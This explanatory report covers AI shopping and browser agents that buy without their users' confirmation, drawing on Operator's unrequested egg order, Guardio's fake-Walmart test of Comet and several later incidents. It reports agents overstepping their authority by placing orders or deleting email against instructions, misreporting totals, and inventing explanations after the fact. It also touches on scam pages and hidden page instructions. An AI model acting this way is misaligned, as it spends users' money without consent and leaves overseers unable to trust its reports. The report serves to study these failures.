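# AI shopping and browser agents that buy without the user's confirmation

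## How can a browser agent spend its user's money?

A browser agent is an AI model that operates a web browser for its user by reading pages, clicking and typing. People use these agents to fill in forms, book travel and order groceries. Buying something online takes the same actions as other web tasks, so an agent that can shop can usually also buy. Since early 2025, users have reported orders that they never approved. This problem hardly arises with an ordinary chatbot. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, distinguishes the two by whether they can act, noting that a chatbot helps to draft an email while an agent can also send it.

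OpenAI released Operator, an early agent of this type, in January 2025 to US subscribers of its most expensive plan. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) listed ordering groceries as one of Operator's everyday uses. In July 2025, the company merged Operator into ChatGPT as ChatGPT agent. Meta released a free agent called Muse in September 2026.

### The loop

A browser agent works in a short cycle that it may repeat dozens of times in one task. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), which describes the model behind Operator, divides the cycle into perception, reasoning and action. The model receives a screenshot of the browser, writes out its reasoning about what to do next based on this and earlier screenshots, and then produces an action, such as a click, a scroll or typed text. A new screenshot shows the result. The agent stops when the model concludes that the task is complete or that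 it needs the user.

The model only outputs a request for each action. In Microsoft's instructions for developers, the developer's own program carries out the request, takes a new screenshot and sends it back to the model. This repeats until the model outputs no more requests or the developer stops the loop.

This cycle has no separate step for payment. The agent presses a "Place order" button with the same command it uses to press "Next page". A purchase gets special treatment only if the model recognizes what the button does and holds back, or if something outside the model steps in, such as a program that pauses the loop or a payment service that withholds the card.

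### An order from search to final button

Suppose a user asks an agent to order milk, bread and ice cream from a supermarket's website. The agent opens the site, types "milk" into the search box, picks a carton from the results and clicks to add it to the cart. It does the same for the bread. If the ice cream is out of stock, the agent has to leave it out, choose another or ask the user. This happened when a reporter tested Operator for *Are You Ready to Let an AI Agent Shop for You?*, a July 2025 article from AARP, the American organization for older people. Operator mentioned that the ice cream on the list was out of stock and asked whether a different brand of plant-based hot dogs would do. The reporter stopped it when it was ready to pay.

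The agent goes from the cart to the checkout page, which brings together the delivery address, a time slot, fees, possibly a tip, the payment card and the total. Pressing the final button at the bottom of the page commits the user to paying. Until then, the user can remove items or close the window without owing anything.

The earlier steps cost the user nothing, but they can harm other people. The Verge, a technology news site, tried Muse on The RealReal, a second-hand luxury shop that reserves an item for 20 minutes at a time. Radar Digital's *Meta AI agent reserves luxury products for hours* (2026) reports that the agent repeatedly renewed its reservations on ten products for hours without buying any, so other shoppers temporarily couldn't buy one-of-a-kind pieces.

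Once the agent has placed an order, the user depends on others to undo it. The shop often places a hold on the money first, called an authorization, and collects the payment later. Link, a digital wallet run by the payments company Stripe, gives merchants up to seven days to collect; if they do not, the hold expires and the user pays nothing. If the shop agrees to cancel before it collects, the user can avoid the charge. After that, the remedy is a return or a refund. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, Meta advertises free returns and a return guarantee on eligible purchases that Muse makes through Link. These presumably help more with a shirt than with groceries, which spoil, or with the fee for a completed delivery.

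Link's wallet for agents requires the user's approval before the agent can pay. The agent fills the cart, goes to checkout and sends Link a "spend request" with a maximum amount. The user approves or refuses with a fingerprint, face scan or passkey (a login key stored on the user's device). If the user approves, Link places a hold for that amount and issues the agent a one-time card to complete the order. If the user does nothing, the request lapses after either 10 or 30 minutes (Link's help page gives both figures). Because the user approves before the money is committed, the agent can still fail to complete the order or complete a different one.

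### Access and authority

OpenAI designed Operator to hand control back to the user for logins and payment details, and promised that the agent would neither collect nor take screenshots of what the user typed during the handover. But most large shops store their customers' cards and addresses, so once the user has logged in, the checkout page typically appears with the address filled in and a card already selected. Unless the shop asks for the card's security code again, the agent can then pay without knowing the card number or handing back control for payment details.

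A login can also last longer than the task the user provided it for. Operator's settings included a single control for logging out of all sites, which suggests that some sessions stayed open after a task ended. If a user logs in on Monday so that the agent can look up last month's order, the agent may still be able to place a new one on Thursday.

An agent's access is what it is technically able to do, and its authority is what the user has permitted it to do. Logging in to a shop gives the agent access to everything the account can do, including spending, though the user may only have permitted it to check the price of eggs. Meta acknowledges this gap in its rules for Muse. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reports the company's position that every purchase needs its own approval, even if the shopper has already connected the store and saved a payment method.

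Users can also give permission in advance, called pre-approval, so that the agent need not ask again before it acts. In *Giving agents the ability to pay*, from April 2026, Stripe still required a person to review each request, but planned to let users set spending limits and choose when an agent could go ahead alone. Link now advertises a choice between approving the amount of each purchase and approving a budget. An agent that spends within such a budget, on the sort of thing the user had in mind, has authority without asking about each purchase. However, an agent can stay within a budget while buying something that the user would never have agreed to.

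### Three kinds of unconfirmed purchase

A confirmation is a pause in which the agent states what it is about to do and waits for the user's yes. At Operator's launch OpenAI explained that it had trained the model to ask before submitting an order, so that the user could check the work before it became permanent. An unconfirmed purchase is an order, or part of one, that an agent brought about and the user had not knowingly approved. The term covers three rather different failures:

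- **The user never asked to buy.** The request was to find or compare something, and the agent placed an order anyway. Operator did this in February 2025, when it bought a dozen eggs for a user who had asked it only to find cheap ones. The agent had access and no authority to buy at all.
- **The user asked to buy but did not approve the item, price or seller.** Here the agent has some authority and oversteps it, say by ordering the wrong laptop or by ordering the right one from a shop that the user would have avoided.
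- **An unrequested item slipped into an order that the user approved.** A user might agree to a grocery order of $62 without noticing that $6 of it pays for a trial membership.

One question at checkout does not deal with all of these cases. Any question should stop an order from a user who only wanted information, provided the agent waits for the answer. A wrong item is harder to catch, because the question has to name the product, the price and the seller. Link warns users that they approve only the proposed amount and are responsible for whatever the agent buys, even if it accidentally orders a different product from the one it first showed them. The user will catch the membership in the grocery order only if the confirmation lists every line and the user reads them all. The membership is also the most awkward case to complain about afterwards, because there is a record of the user saying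 yes.

AI shopping agents often make wrong choices. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) describes a trial in which Visa sent 22 agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Each agent made 15 shopping trips, and only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misread what the shopper wanted or did not know what to ask. The trial measured how well agents choose, not how often they buy without approval, but it gives an idea of how often users would find a mistake if asked to confirm a purchase.

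### Buy buttons inside chatbots

Some purchases through an AI company's product involve no browser agent. OpenAI's Instant Checkout let users complete a purchase inside a ChatGPT conversation, until the company moved away from the feature. Wahba notes that customers of the American retailer Target can describe an occasion to ChatGPT, get suggestions and buy the products in a single checkout. When the user has to press a buy button, the software can't easily place an order the user never asked for, though the user can still press the button without reading closely.

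Amazon's "Buy for Me" leaves the decision to buy with the shopper but automates the checkout. When Amazon does not sell a product itself, the shopper can tap a button to have Amazon's AI handle the payment and place the order with another retailer, according to AARP. The AI can still get details of the order wrong.

### How widely agents bought things by late 2026

In June 2026, browser agents could hardly spend their users' money at all. *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Matt Maher, founder of the technology research firm M7 Innovations, said on a Fortune conference panel that a customer could not easily get an agent to complete a purchase. He blamed security protocols, missing standards and retailers that blocked outside agents.

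That description was out of date within about three months. Meta launched Muse in the United States on September 8, and two weeks later CBS News' *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit* reported that it was at the top of Apple's App Store. Muse goes through checkout and shows the user the total for approval before it pays (Sataua, 2026, *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out*). It pays through Stripe, using a payment method saved in Link at the more than one million businesses that accept Link and a single-use virtual card elsewhere. In November OpenAI introduced its own wallet, which lets agents pay within limits the customer sets.

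Retailers' resistance has changed the least of Maher's three obstacles. Amazon was still blocking outside agents in October, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026). The lack of standards has mattered less than the panel expected, because an agent that uses a shop's ordinary pages does not need a standard. The best evidence is in *Agentic BFCM* (2026) by Forter, a fraud-prevention company, which counts the orders that agents place with merchants on its network. It separates agents that use the store's pages, which are browser agents in the sense used here, from those that check out through a protocol, a technical channel that the store provides for them. The share of agent orders placed through store pages rose from 15% in the week of September 7 to 80% in the week of November 23, when Muse alone accounted for 53% of all agent orders.

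Agent purchases are still a tiny share of online shopping. Forter recorded 197 times as many agent orders in the days around Black Friday as in the 2025 peak season, but that multiple mostly reflects how few there were before. Huxiu's *美国黑五消费* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, cites Forter for a share of 0.4% of online orders and 0.2% of their value. Forter also found that the average agent order is more than twice the size of a direct purchase ($218 against $98), which would imply a share of value nearer 0.9%, so the two shares were probably calculated on different bases. Either way the share is below 1%, and International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026) gives the same figure. Stripe's share appears to be lower still. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) relays a New York Times report that Stripe recorded $20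 million in agent orders from Black Friday to Cyber Monday, about 0.05% of the $40 billion in payments of every kind that it recorded over the same weekend a year earlier.

*What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (Bisaha, 2026) reports a National Retail Federation figure that 59% of US shoppers planned to use AI for holiday shopping. That figure covers any planned use, including only getting gift ideas, so it doesn't measure how many people would let AI buy for them. Wahba reports that only 23% of adults trust generative AI to handle transactions for them.

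## What happened when Operator bought the eggs?

Almost everything known about the egg order comes from Geoffrey Fowler, the technology columnist who paid for it. He spent a week trying out Operator soon after its release and described it in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025). Operator had managed some of his tasks, such as booking a restaurant table, and failed at others, such as getting a date right on a calendar. He meant the egg task as research. He thought cheap eggs were impossible to find in his neighborhood at the time, and he wanted to see what Operator would find.

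### From the request to the card alert

Fowler asked Operator to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" and gave it his address. Operator needed his logins to search the grocery delivery services, so he provided them. He didn't realize then that this also let it use the credit cards saved in those accounts.

Operator first found a dozen eggs for $5.99 on a site called Mercato and identified the site's $20 minimum order. Fowler told it that it could add more eggs to check the final price, but Operator moved its search to Instacart. It kept clicking without messaging him, and he walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, his credit card app alerted him to a purchase on Instacart. The whole process had taken less than ten minutes.

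Operator reported the purchase in its own window, but only after it had placed the order. When Fowler saw the alert, he first wondered how to stop it, and he worried that more purchases might follow. He doesn't mention trying to cancel the order, and the eggs arrived at his door.

OpenAI had a safeguard called watch mode, which stops Operator on sensitive sites when the user is not looking. OpenAI's examples of such sites were email and financial services. Watch mode apparently did not cover Instacart, since Operator carried on after Fowler had left.

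### The bill

Fowler paid $31.43:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| One dozen large white eggs | $13.19 |
| Delivery fee | $7.99 |
| Service fees | $4.00 |
| Tip | $3.00 |
| Priority fee | $3.00 |
| Bag fee | $0.25 |
| **Total** | **$31.43** |

Operator declined an offer of Instacart membership, avoiding at least one extra expense. Fowler could not work out why it had chosen these eggs, which cost more than twice as much as the ones on Mercato. The difference in total cost was probably smaller, because reaching Mercato's minimum order with only $5.99 cartons would take four of them, or $23.96 before any delivery charge. Without the tip and the priority fee, the Instacart order would have cost $25.43. If Operator had reported these eggs to Fowler instead of buying them, the search result would have been disappointing but defensible.

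Operator reported a total of $19.68 to him, which is $11.75 too low. Fowler thinks Instacart's checkout screen probably obscured some of the fees. If his list of charges is right, that can't be the full explanation, because no combination of them adds up to $19.68. Operator may have misread a number or copied an earlier estimate. It did misread a price that week on the website of Comcast, Fowler's internet provider, where it reported a plan at $13 a month when the page showed a plan costing $13 less than his current one.

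Even if Operator had asked Fowler to approve an order at the wrong total of $19.68 and he had agreed, he would not have knowingly approved the $31.43 he paid.

### Misreading the request and skipping the question

Operator made two mistakes, and either could have happened without the other. It treated a request for information as a request to buy, and it placed the order without asking first.

If Operator had misread Fowler's request but still asked him to confirm the purchase, the mistake would have cost him nothing, because he could have said no. In the opposite case, an agent correctly understands that its user wants to buy something but doesn't ask for confirmation. It may get everything right, or it may order the wrong product, which the user discovers only on delivery.

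OpenAI had this second case in mind when it wrote its rule. Its *Operator System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety tests and safeguards, gives the example of a user who asks Operator to buy a pair of shoes. Operator must still get explicit confirmation before it completes the purchase, because it might have picked the wrong pair. The model had made a similar mistake in a trial of 100 typical tasks without safeguards, when it ordered a wrong item for a food delivery.

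Operator's standing instructions likewise required it to ask for final confirmation before submitting a purchase, but not before adding items to a cart. Willison (2025), in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*, published a copy of the instructions that Johann Rehberger had obtained a few days after the launch. Under these instructions, Operator could put eggs in a cart and look for the full price without asking Fowler, but it needed Fowler's permission to submit the order.

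As far as OpenAI has described it, the safeguard for purchases at that time was training and instructions meant to make Operator ask the user first. When it failed to ask, apparently nothing else stopped it from placing the order. Fowler wrote that Operator "actively broke out" of its guardrails, which suggests more of a barrier than OpenAI has described.

### Could the request have implied an order?

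Operator had some grounds for treating Fowler's request as an instruction to buy. He wanted eggs that he could "have delivered", gave a delivery address, and logged in to accounts Operator could use to order them. A human assistant given the same information might well conclude that he wanted the eggs ordered. People also sometimes say "find" when they mean "book" or "buy". When OpenAI demonstrated Operator at its launch, a team member asked it to find him house cleaners for the following week. A few minutes later, he included "cleaner's coming" in a list of errands he had got done.

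Instacart had also presented Operator to its customers as a way to order. Its launch-day post, *Ordering Groceries With an AI Agent, Like OpenAI's Operator*, suggested using the agent to fill the fridge or send a care package, but the sample request in the post was only to fill a cart.

But the address and the logins are weak evidence that Fowler wanted Operator to buy the eggs. He would have had to provide both even if he only wanted a price search, because Operator needed the address to find the cheapest delivered eggs and the logins to search at all. His only other instruction, about Mercato, suggests that he did only want a search, since it allowed Operator to add eggs to the cart in order to check a price.

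Fowler also asked Operator to go into his Comcast account and "see if you can find me a less-expensive plan". After he logged in, Operator looked for a plan and told him about it. He doesn't report any attempt to switch him to it. The cases don't match exactly, because the wording was a little more tentative than in the egg request and changing an internet contract is a bigger step than buying groceries. Still, being asked to "find" something in a logged-in account did not lead Operator to make a transaction there. Fowler's own reading of the egg request is the more natural one, though reading it as a request to buy is not absurd. This one case can't show why an agent might act on the less natural reading.

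Even if Operator was right that Fowler wanted the eggs, it still had to ask before buying them. OpenAI's launch demonstration included an almost identical situation. The presenter uploaded a shopping list that included eggs and asked Operator to "buy" the items on Instacart, where he had already logged in. Operator filled the cart but came back to him before ordering, which gave him a chance to check the cart and change it. He took over the browser, added more eggs and then told Operator that it could place the order. The demonstration is good evidence of how OpenAI meant Operator to behave, though poor evidence of how it usually behaves.

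The ambiguity of the request doesn't excuse the purchase either. If "find" could reasonably have meant "buy", the request had two plausible readings, and Operator could have asked the user which one was right.

### OpenAI's reply

Fowler took the incident to OpenAI, which told him that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. In a statement, the company added that it was examining "why Operator occasionally doesn't send confirmations". It had already begun work on two changes:

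- stricter requirements for confirmation during transactions;
- better detection of ambiguous situations in which the model should default to asking the user.

The two changes match the two mistakes fairly well. Stricter confirmation would have stopped the order no matter how Operator had interpreted the request. Better detection of ambiguity might have led Operator to ask a question much earlier, perhaps before it went to Instacart's checkout.

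The word "occasionally" in the statement implies that OpenAI knew of other missed confirmations. That would be consistent with its tests before the release, in which the model asked for confirmation in only 92% of the cases where it should have. The statement did not include the number of missed confirmations among real users or a reason for this one.

Other people who tried Operator mostly found that it checked with them often. A round-up of first impressions on the blog thezvi, written about a week after the launch, described it as conservative and likely to ask for verification or clarification several times. The round-up described groceries as a fairly safe errand because the user would look over the basket at checkout and spot any mistakes. *Machine-Readable Ads* (2025), a study of how web agents deal with online advertising, left Operator out of one of its tests because it paused at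 every sensitive action, including purchases. The agents it did test ran on software that let them work without pausing, and in tasks where a subscription would make the job easier, they subscribed in 27 of 30 trials.

The AARP reporter who tested Operator in 2025 also found that it waited for permission to buy groceries, flights and a laptop. This is limited reassurance, because the reporter had not supplied the logins and payment information Operator needed to buy the flights and laptop, whereas Fowler had already given Operator both.

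### How good the evidence is

Fowler's column is strong evidence that the purchase happened. He is a named journalist, and he gives the exact wording of his request and an itemized bill that adds up. The Washington Post also published a photograph of the carton on his doorstep. OpenAI's admission that Operator fell short of its safeguards is even stronger evidence, since the company had every reason to dispute the story if it could. The admission also settles that Operator bought the eggs without confirmation. It is less clear whether OpenAI thought Operator had misread the request, although its promise about ambiguous situations suggests that it did.

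Later accounts don't add independent support. The NZ Herald reprinted Fowler's column, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*, an entry in a public catalogue of harms involving AI, relies on the column as its only report. The entry dates the incident to February 7, 2025, which is probably when the column appeared, because Fowler wrote about the purchase as a past event. It also describes his request as a "price comparison", which is a fair summary but makes the request sound more explicit than it was. Software, not a human investigator, classified the incident as unintentional and as a lack of capability or robustness, so those labels aren't evidence of the cause.

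Neither Fowler nor OpenAI has published a log of what Operator did when it bought the eggs, and Fowler could reconstruct only part of what happened. A log probably existed in some form, because Operator displayed a summary of the model's reasoning as it worked. At the launch demonstration, OpenAI's staff scrolled back through a grocery order and looked at the screenshots and the model's plan one step at a time.

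Without it, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether Operator concluded that Fowler wanted the eggs and didn't ask him to confirm, or pressed the button without recognizing that this would place an order. The second possibility is plausible because the model was looking for a final price and had trouble reading web pages. If that is what happened, stricter rules about when to ask would do little to help, because the model wouldn't recognize that it was about to buy something.

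## What other unapproved purchases have been reported, and how solid are the reports?

Users and security researchers have described several more unapproved purchases since Operator bought the eggs in February 2025, but the evidence for them is weaker. Fowler published his request and an itemized bill, and OpenAI admitted the mistake. Every later report lacks at least one of these three things.

| Case | Who tells the story | The request | Evidence of the charge | Company's reply |
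|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's dozen eggs, February 2025 | The customer, a named journalist | Exact wording | Itemized bill | Admitted a mistake |
| Apple Watch from a fake shop, August 2025 | The researchers who ran the test | Exact wording, but accounts differ | Researchers' description | None when the news broke |
| Online courses for $8,000, early 2026 | A blogger citing Reddit without a link | Three versions | None | None reported |
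| Restaurant booking with a $200 fee, by September 2026 | A news site citing a post on X | Unknown | None beyond the post | None reported |
| Replacement swimsuit, by October 2026 | A Ukrainian site citing another site | Paraphrase | None | None reported; agent unknown |
| 72 eggs, November 2026 | The customer, with a screenshot | Photo of a shopping list | Agent's own message | None reported; agent unknown |

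### Requests for information that ended in a purchase

The swimsuit case is the closest to Fowler's. It appears in InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти зливають особисті дані та купують без дозволу* (2026), a short Ukrainian article whose title means "AI agents leak personal data and buy without permission". A customer had returned a swimsuit and only wanted help choosing a replacement. The agent ordered one, paid with the refund and skipped the usual confirmation step. The article gives her name in Cyrillic, and the English spelling is probably Annika Benning.

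If this account is right, the agent made both of Operator's mistakes. The account mentions a usual confirmation step, which suggests that the agent, like Operator, was supposed to ask before buying. How the agent got access to the refund is less clear. If the shop had kept the money as store credit, the agent could have spent it without using a card, and the customer wouldn't have received a card alert like the one that warned Fowler.

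The article names neither the agent nor the shop, and it gives no price. InternetUA credits another Ukrainian site, so its report is at least secondhand. The report has some indirect support because other journalists have covered a second story in the same article, in which the entrepreneur Shane Mac's agent posted his bank statement in a Slack channel that his whole company could read. *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) reports the same leak but attributes it to several agents sharing one cloud computer, while InternetUA attributes it to a mix-up between the names of chats.

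InternetUA therefore seems to have summarized real complaints, though perhaps with some details wrong. The swimsuit order probably happened in some form, but the claim about the skipped confirmation needs a better source. Mac's agent was Grok Bot, which the article doesn't connect with the swimsuit.

*OpenClaw agent bought an $8000 tutorial by mistake*, a post by Sujith on a site where programmers publish their own articles, describes a far more expensive purchase by OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. In the post, a user wanted to learn about adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on AI models, and the agent had access to a browser with saved payment details. The agent supposedly enrolled the user in ten paid courses without asking, and the user found out from a bank alert.

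The post gives three versions of the user's request: "find learning resources", "enroll in good tutorials", and find courses and enroll in the top-rated ones. The user did not ask for a purchase in the first version, but the other two gave the agent some authority to sign up, so the failure would then lie in the courses it chose and the amount it spent.

The sums are at least possible, since ten courses at $600 to $1,200 each, the range in the post, would cost $6,000 to $12,000. But the title refers to a single tutorial, and the only source is a "Reddit Developer Forum", with no link or username. Sujith calls the report confirmed but doesn't say who confirmed it. Without a first-hand account, the story is unverified and shouldn't count as a known case.

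The story is easier to believe because OpenClaw has overstepped its instructions in a better-sourced incident. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked OpenClaw to suggest emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked for weeks on a test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent started deleting emails and carried on when she told it to stop. Yue described the incident herself on X. OpenClaw ignored an instruction far clearer than "find learning resources", but that is no evidence that anyone lost $8,000.

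### Bookings and cancellations by Instinct

Instinct is a personal-assistant bot that people message through iMessage or WhatsApp. Users can connect it to a credit card, a Google account and the password manager 1Password, which could give it access to many shops and services. Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026) collects several complaints about it. In one, Instinct booked a restaurant table for a man in Los Angeles without his authorization, leaving him with a $200 fee.

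A reservation is different from an ordinary order, but one with a fee attached commits the customer to paying if he doesn't turn up or cancels too late. The article doesn't give his request, so it is hard to tell which kind of failure this was. He might have asked only which restaurants had tables available, or he might have asked for a table and got one at the wrong restaurant or on the wrong evening. In the second case, Instinct had some authority to book.

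The article is also inconsistent about the fee, which is a no-show fee in the headline and a cancellation fee in the text. A no-show fee would suggest that the man didn't know about the booking, or didn't manage to cancel it, before the meal, whereas a cancellation fee would mean that someone cancelled the booking too late to avoid the charge.

Another user asked Instinct to look up the terms for cancelling a flight. The bot allegedly cancelled the flight before showing what that would cost. This was not a purchase, but it resembles the first egg order because the user asked for information about a transaction and the agent carried it out. Losing a flight can also cost much more than an unwanted grocery delivery.

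Readers can trace both complaints to the people who made them, unlike the swimsuit story, because Direct Message News links to the original posts on X. But the article includes no booking records and no reply from Instinct's developer. Its main argument is that Instinct's investors are counting on other people to pay for the bot's mistakes, so Direct Message News had a reason to pick striking examples. The article also doesn't explain how Instinct makes bookings, and the bot may not be a browser agent in the strict sense.

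### An Apple Watch from a fake Walmart

The best evidence after the first egg order comes from a test of Comet, a browser with a built-in agent made by the AI company Perplexity. Guardio, a company that sells protection against online scams, published the test in August 2025 as *Scamlexity*. The researchers, Nati Tal and Shaked Chen, created a fake Walmart shop with a single prompt to Lovable, an AI tool for building websites. They opened the shop in Comet, as a customer might after clicking on a misleading advertisement, and told the agent, "Buy me an Apple Watch."

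Guardio built a fake Walmart shop and tested Comet on it. Comet searched the page's code for the right buttons, added a watch to the cart, filled in the address and card details saved in the browser, and completed the checkout without asking for confirmation. It apparently ignored several signs that the site did not belong to Walmart. The test shows what a scammer could have obtained, but no actual theft took place.

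Unlike Fowler, the imagined customer did ask the agent to buy something, but the request for a watch left the model, size and price open. The customer had not knowingly approved the seller either, because the shop was posing as Walmart. Comet is not solely to blame for that, since the customer had opened the fake shop before giving it any instructions. Guardio also describes a hypothetical shopper who asks for the best deal on sneakers and gets a completed purchase from a fake shop. In that example the agent would have treated "find" as "buy", but Guardio did not report testing it.

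Sources differ on what the researchers asked Comet to do. Moonlock's *AI browsers are clueless about phishing and scams, study finds* reports that they told Comet they had found the page, and asked it to buy the watch and complete all the forms and the checkout. That wording would have given Comet explicit permission to check out. Comet would still have chosen the watch and paid an unknown seller, but its failure to pause would look more like following instructions. Guardio's own report gives only the short instruction, and it deserves more weight because it is the first-hand source.

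Guardio ran the test "multiple times." In some runs Comet refused because it suspected a scam, in others it asked the user to complete the checkout by hand, and in others it paid. Guardio doesn't report the total number of runs or how many ended in each outcome, so payment could have been rare or common.

News reports made the results sound more precise than they were. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Comet only occasionally stopped to hand the checkout to the user, which implies that it usually went ahead with the purchase, but Guardio's wording doesn't support that. CyberInsider reported that Comet completed the purchase in "several" runs, which is closer to Guardio's wording but still gives no rate.

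The Australian technology news site iTnews got a different result when it tested Comet, which filled a cart with the requested goods but would not check out. *AI browsers fall for scams and phishing, security researchers say*, the site's article, describes Comet as refusing to enter personal or payment details or to complete transactions automatically. This result is compatible with Guardio's, because Comet also stopped in some of Guardio's runs. The shops or browser settings may also have differed.

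Even one completed checkout in Guardio's tests shows that Comet had no fixed barrier that always stopped it before payment, though it can't show how often customers would have lost money. The variation between runs suggests that whether Comet paused depended largely on how the model behaved each time.

Guardio has a commercial interest in making AI browsers look unsafe, and it uses the report to advertise its own scam detection. But it also disclosed the runs in which Comet refused or paused, which weakened its case. CyberInsider noted that Perplexity had not yet responded publicly to the findings.

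Malicious web pages can also cause purchases with hidden instructions that the agent mistakes for the user's, but the fake Walmart site relied only on looking like a real shop.

### Eggs that were not on the list

In November 2026, Matt Smith, who works at the investment firm Rebellionaire, received 72 eggs he had not asked for. He had given an AI agent a photo of his shopping list and later asked it to explain the eggs. *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why* (Landymore, 2026) reports the exchange from a screenshot Smith shared on X. The agent replied that it had put four cartons of 18 eggs "in the cart you checked out". It could find no note explaining why it had chosen four.

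The agent then suggested that it had misread the line for eggs in the photo. Smith pointed out that his list had no line for eggs, and the agent said it had added them "without any reason".

By the agent's account, then, Smith placed the order himself. He had asked for groceries and approved a cart that contained eggs he had never requested. This was a different failure from Operator's, though both involved eggs. The title of Landymore's article, in which the agent "randomly ordered" the eggs, obscures the difference. Smith could have caught the mistake at checkout, whether or not the agent also asked him to confirm the contents.

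The agent's account is unreliable, however. Within a few messages it gave an explanation based on a line that didn't exist, then withdrew it as soon as Smith objected. Language models can produce a plausible reason for an earlier action without having any record of why they took it. The agent's statement that Smith checked out the cart could be wrong in the same way. It is somewhat more credible than the explanation about the list, because Smith would know whether he had pressed the button, and Landymore doesn't report him disputing it.

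Smith is a named customer describing his own delivery, and his screenshot shows the agent's words, so this is the best-sourced complaint from a customer since Fowler's. But Landymore doesn't name the agent, reports no reply from its developer and gives no receipt, so readers can't tell what access the agent had to Smith's accounts or whether it worked through a browser. Smith attributed the eggs to a hallucination, meaning that the model had made something up, which describes the mistake reasonably well but doesn't explain what caused it.

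### Why the true frequency is unknown

We can't tell from these cases how often agents buy things without approval, because the cases became public by chance. Fowler had a newspaper column, and a news site noticed Smith's post on X. Someone who returned an unwanted lamp without posting about it would have left no public record. Unusual purchases, such as 72 eggs, are also more likely to get attention than ordinary ones. The AI Incident Database can't correct for this, because its entry on the first egg order relies on Fowler's column.

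Publicity can also exaggerate the problem, because a dramatic claim, such as the one about the $8,000 courses, can spread without anyone having checked it. Direct Message News asserts that Instinct's mistakes "are not edge cases", but it cites only a few anecdotes and gives no count of the bookings that went well.

Banks and shops may not know which purchases were unapproved. In Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* (2026), Aaron Painter, chief executive of the identity-verification company Nametag, says that banks hold customers responsible for a purchase once they have authorized an AI to act. The retailer sees activity in a customer's account and assumes the customer is shopping. An unwanted order may therefore be missing from the bank's fraud figures, and if the customer sends the goods back, the shop may record an ordinary return.

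The records needed to identify such an order are also scattered. The agent's developer may have the customer's request, while the shop has the order and the bank has the payment. A proposal in Fortune (2026) would link these records with a short-lived task reference, an identifier shared by the companies involved. Without such a link, an investigator would struggle to compare what the customer asked for with what the agent bought.

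Developers are probably in the best position to count these purchases, but while their logs can show that an agent placed an order without asking first, they can't always show whether the user wanted it. Some users would be happy with a purchase they never confirmed, and others, like Smith, may approve a cart without noticing what is in it. To count every kind of unconfirmed purchase, a developer would have to ask a sample of users about their orders as well as search the logs for orders placed without asking.

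SmarterArticles reports that researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon found agents exceeding the authority their users had granted in 19.2% of thousands of test runs. The article then applies this rate to assistants in general, but the rate depends on the tasks the researchers chose, and everyday requests may give an agent fewer opportunities to overstep. Exceeding authority also covers much more than making unapproved purchases. The figure is good evidence that agents still exceeded their instructions in late 2026, but it doesn't show that a fifth of their orders were unapproved.

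Businesses' precautions are even weaker evidence. *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents* (Stoltz, 2026) reports that United Airlines banned AI agents from booking flights for customers in November 2026. According to *AI Flight Bookings* (Grace L., 2026), the airline was concerned that unauthorized assistants could make unwanted purchases, change reservations or spend travelers' frequent-flyer miles. United may have seen such incidents, but a warning that they could happen doesn't show how often they have. Purchases made with miles are another gap in the records, because they may leave little or nothing on a card statement.

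The number of public cases is a poor guide to how often agents make unapproved purchases. At Forter's average of $218 per order, Stripe's $20 million in agent orders over the Black Friday weekend would be about 92,000 orders. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the two companies see different merchants. If one order in a thousand were unapproved, there would have been about 90 cases on Stripe alone that weekend, or about 900 if it were one in a hundred. Most would probably have involved modest sums and ended in a return or a complaint, so a handful of news stories is compatible with either rate.

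Any rate of unapproved purchases would also apply only to the agents tested, at the time they were tested. An average across all agents could hide the difference between one that almost always asks before buying and one that often doesn't.

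## Why would an agent take "find" or "compare" as permission to buy?

At least six causes are possible, and several may contribute to the same order. The user's wording may be ambiguous, or the agent may have learned in training that shopping tasks end with a purchase. Some shops reveal their fees only at checkout, so an agent comparing full prices has to reach the page where it can place the order. The agent may also treat a saved card as consent to buy, treat permission for one step as permission for the next, or make a mistake partway through a long task.

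Experiments partly support the explanations about wording, access and agents stretching the permission they were given, but most of these experiments tested coding agents. The evidence on training is indirect. The effects of shop design and long tasks on unapproved purchases are still conjecture.

Suppose a user tells an agent to "compare prices for a 12-pack of batteries". The user has an account and a saved card at each of two shops. One lists the pack at $11.49 with free delivery, and the other at $8.99 with a delivery fee added at checkout. The agent should report both totals and buy nothing.

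The 19.2% rate that SmarterArticles reported comes from the broadest experiment on agents that exceed their instructions. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) developed 286 test tasks from 44 real cases, with 34 of the tasks in e-commerce. In each task, the agent was free to overstep but could finish without doing so. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort in three agent programs, for a total of 6,864 runs. They overstepped in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, depending on the combination of model, effort level and program.

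Every task put some pressure on the agent, such as an ambiguous phrase or a tempting shortcut. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures and in 17.6% when the pressure came from malicious instructions or forged permissions. Agents therefore overstep even without an attacker. Several of the ordinary pressures resemble the six explanations, but the overall rate doesn't show how much each one contributes.

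### Indirect requests

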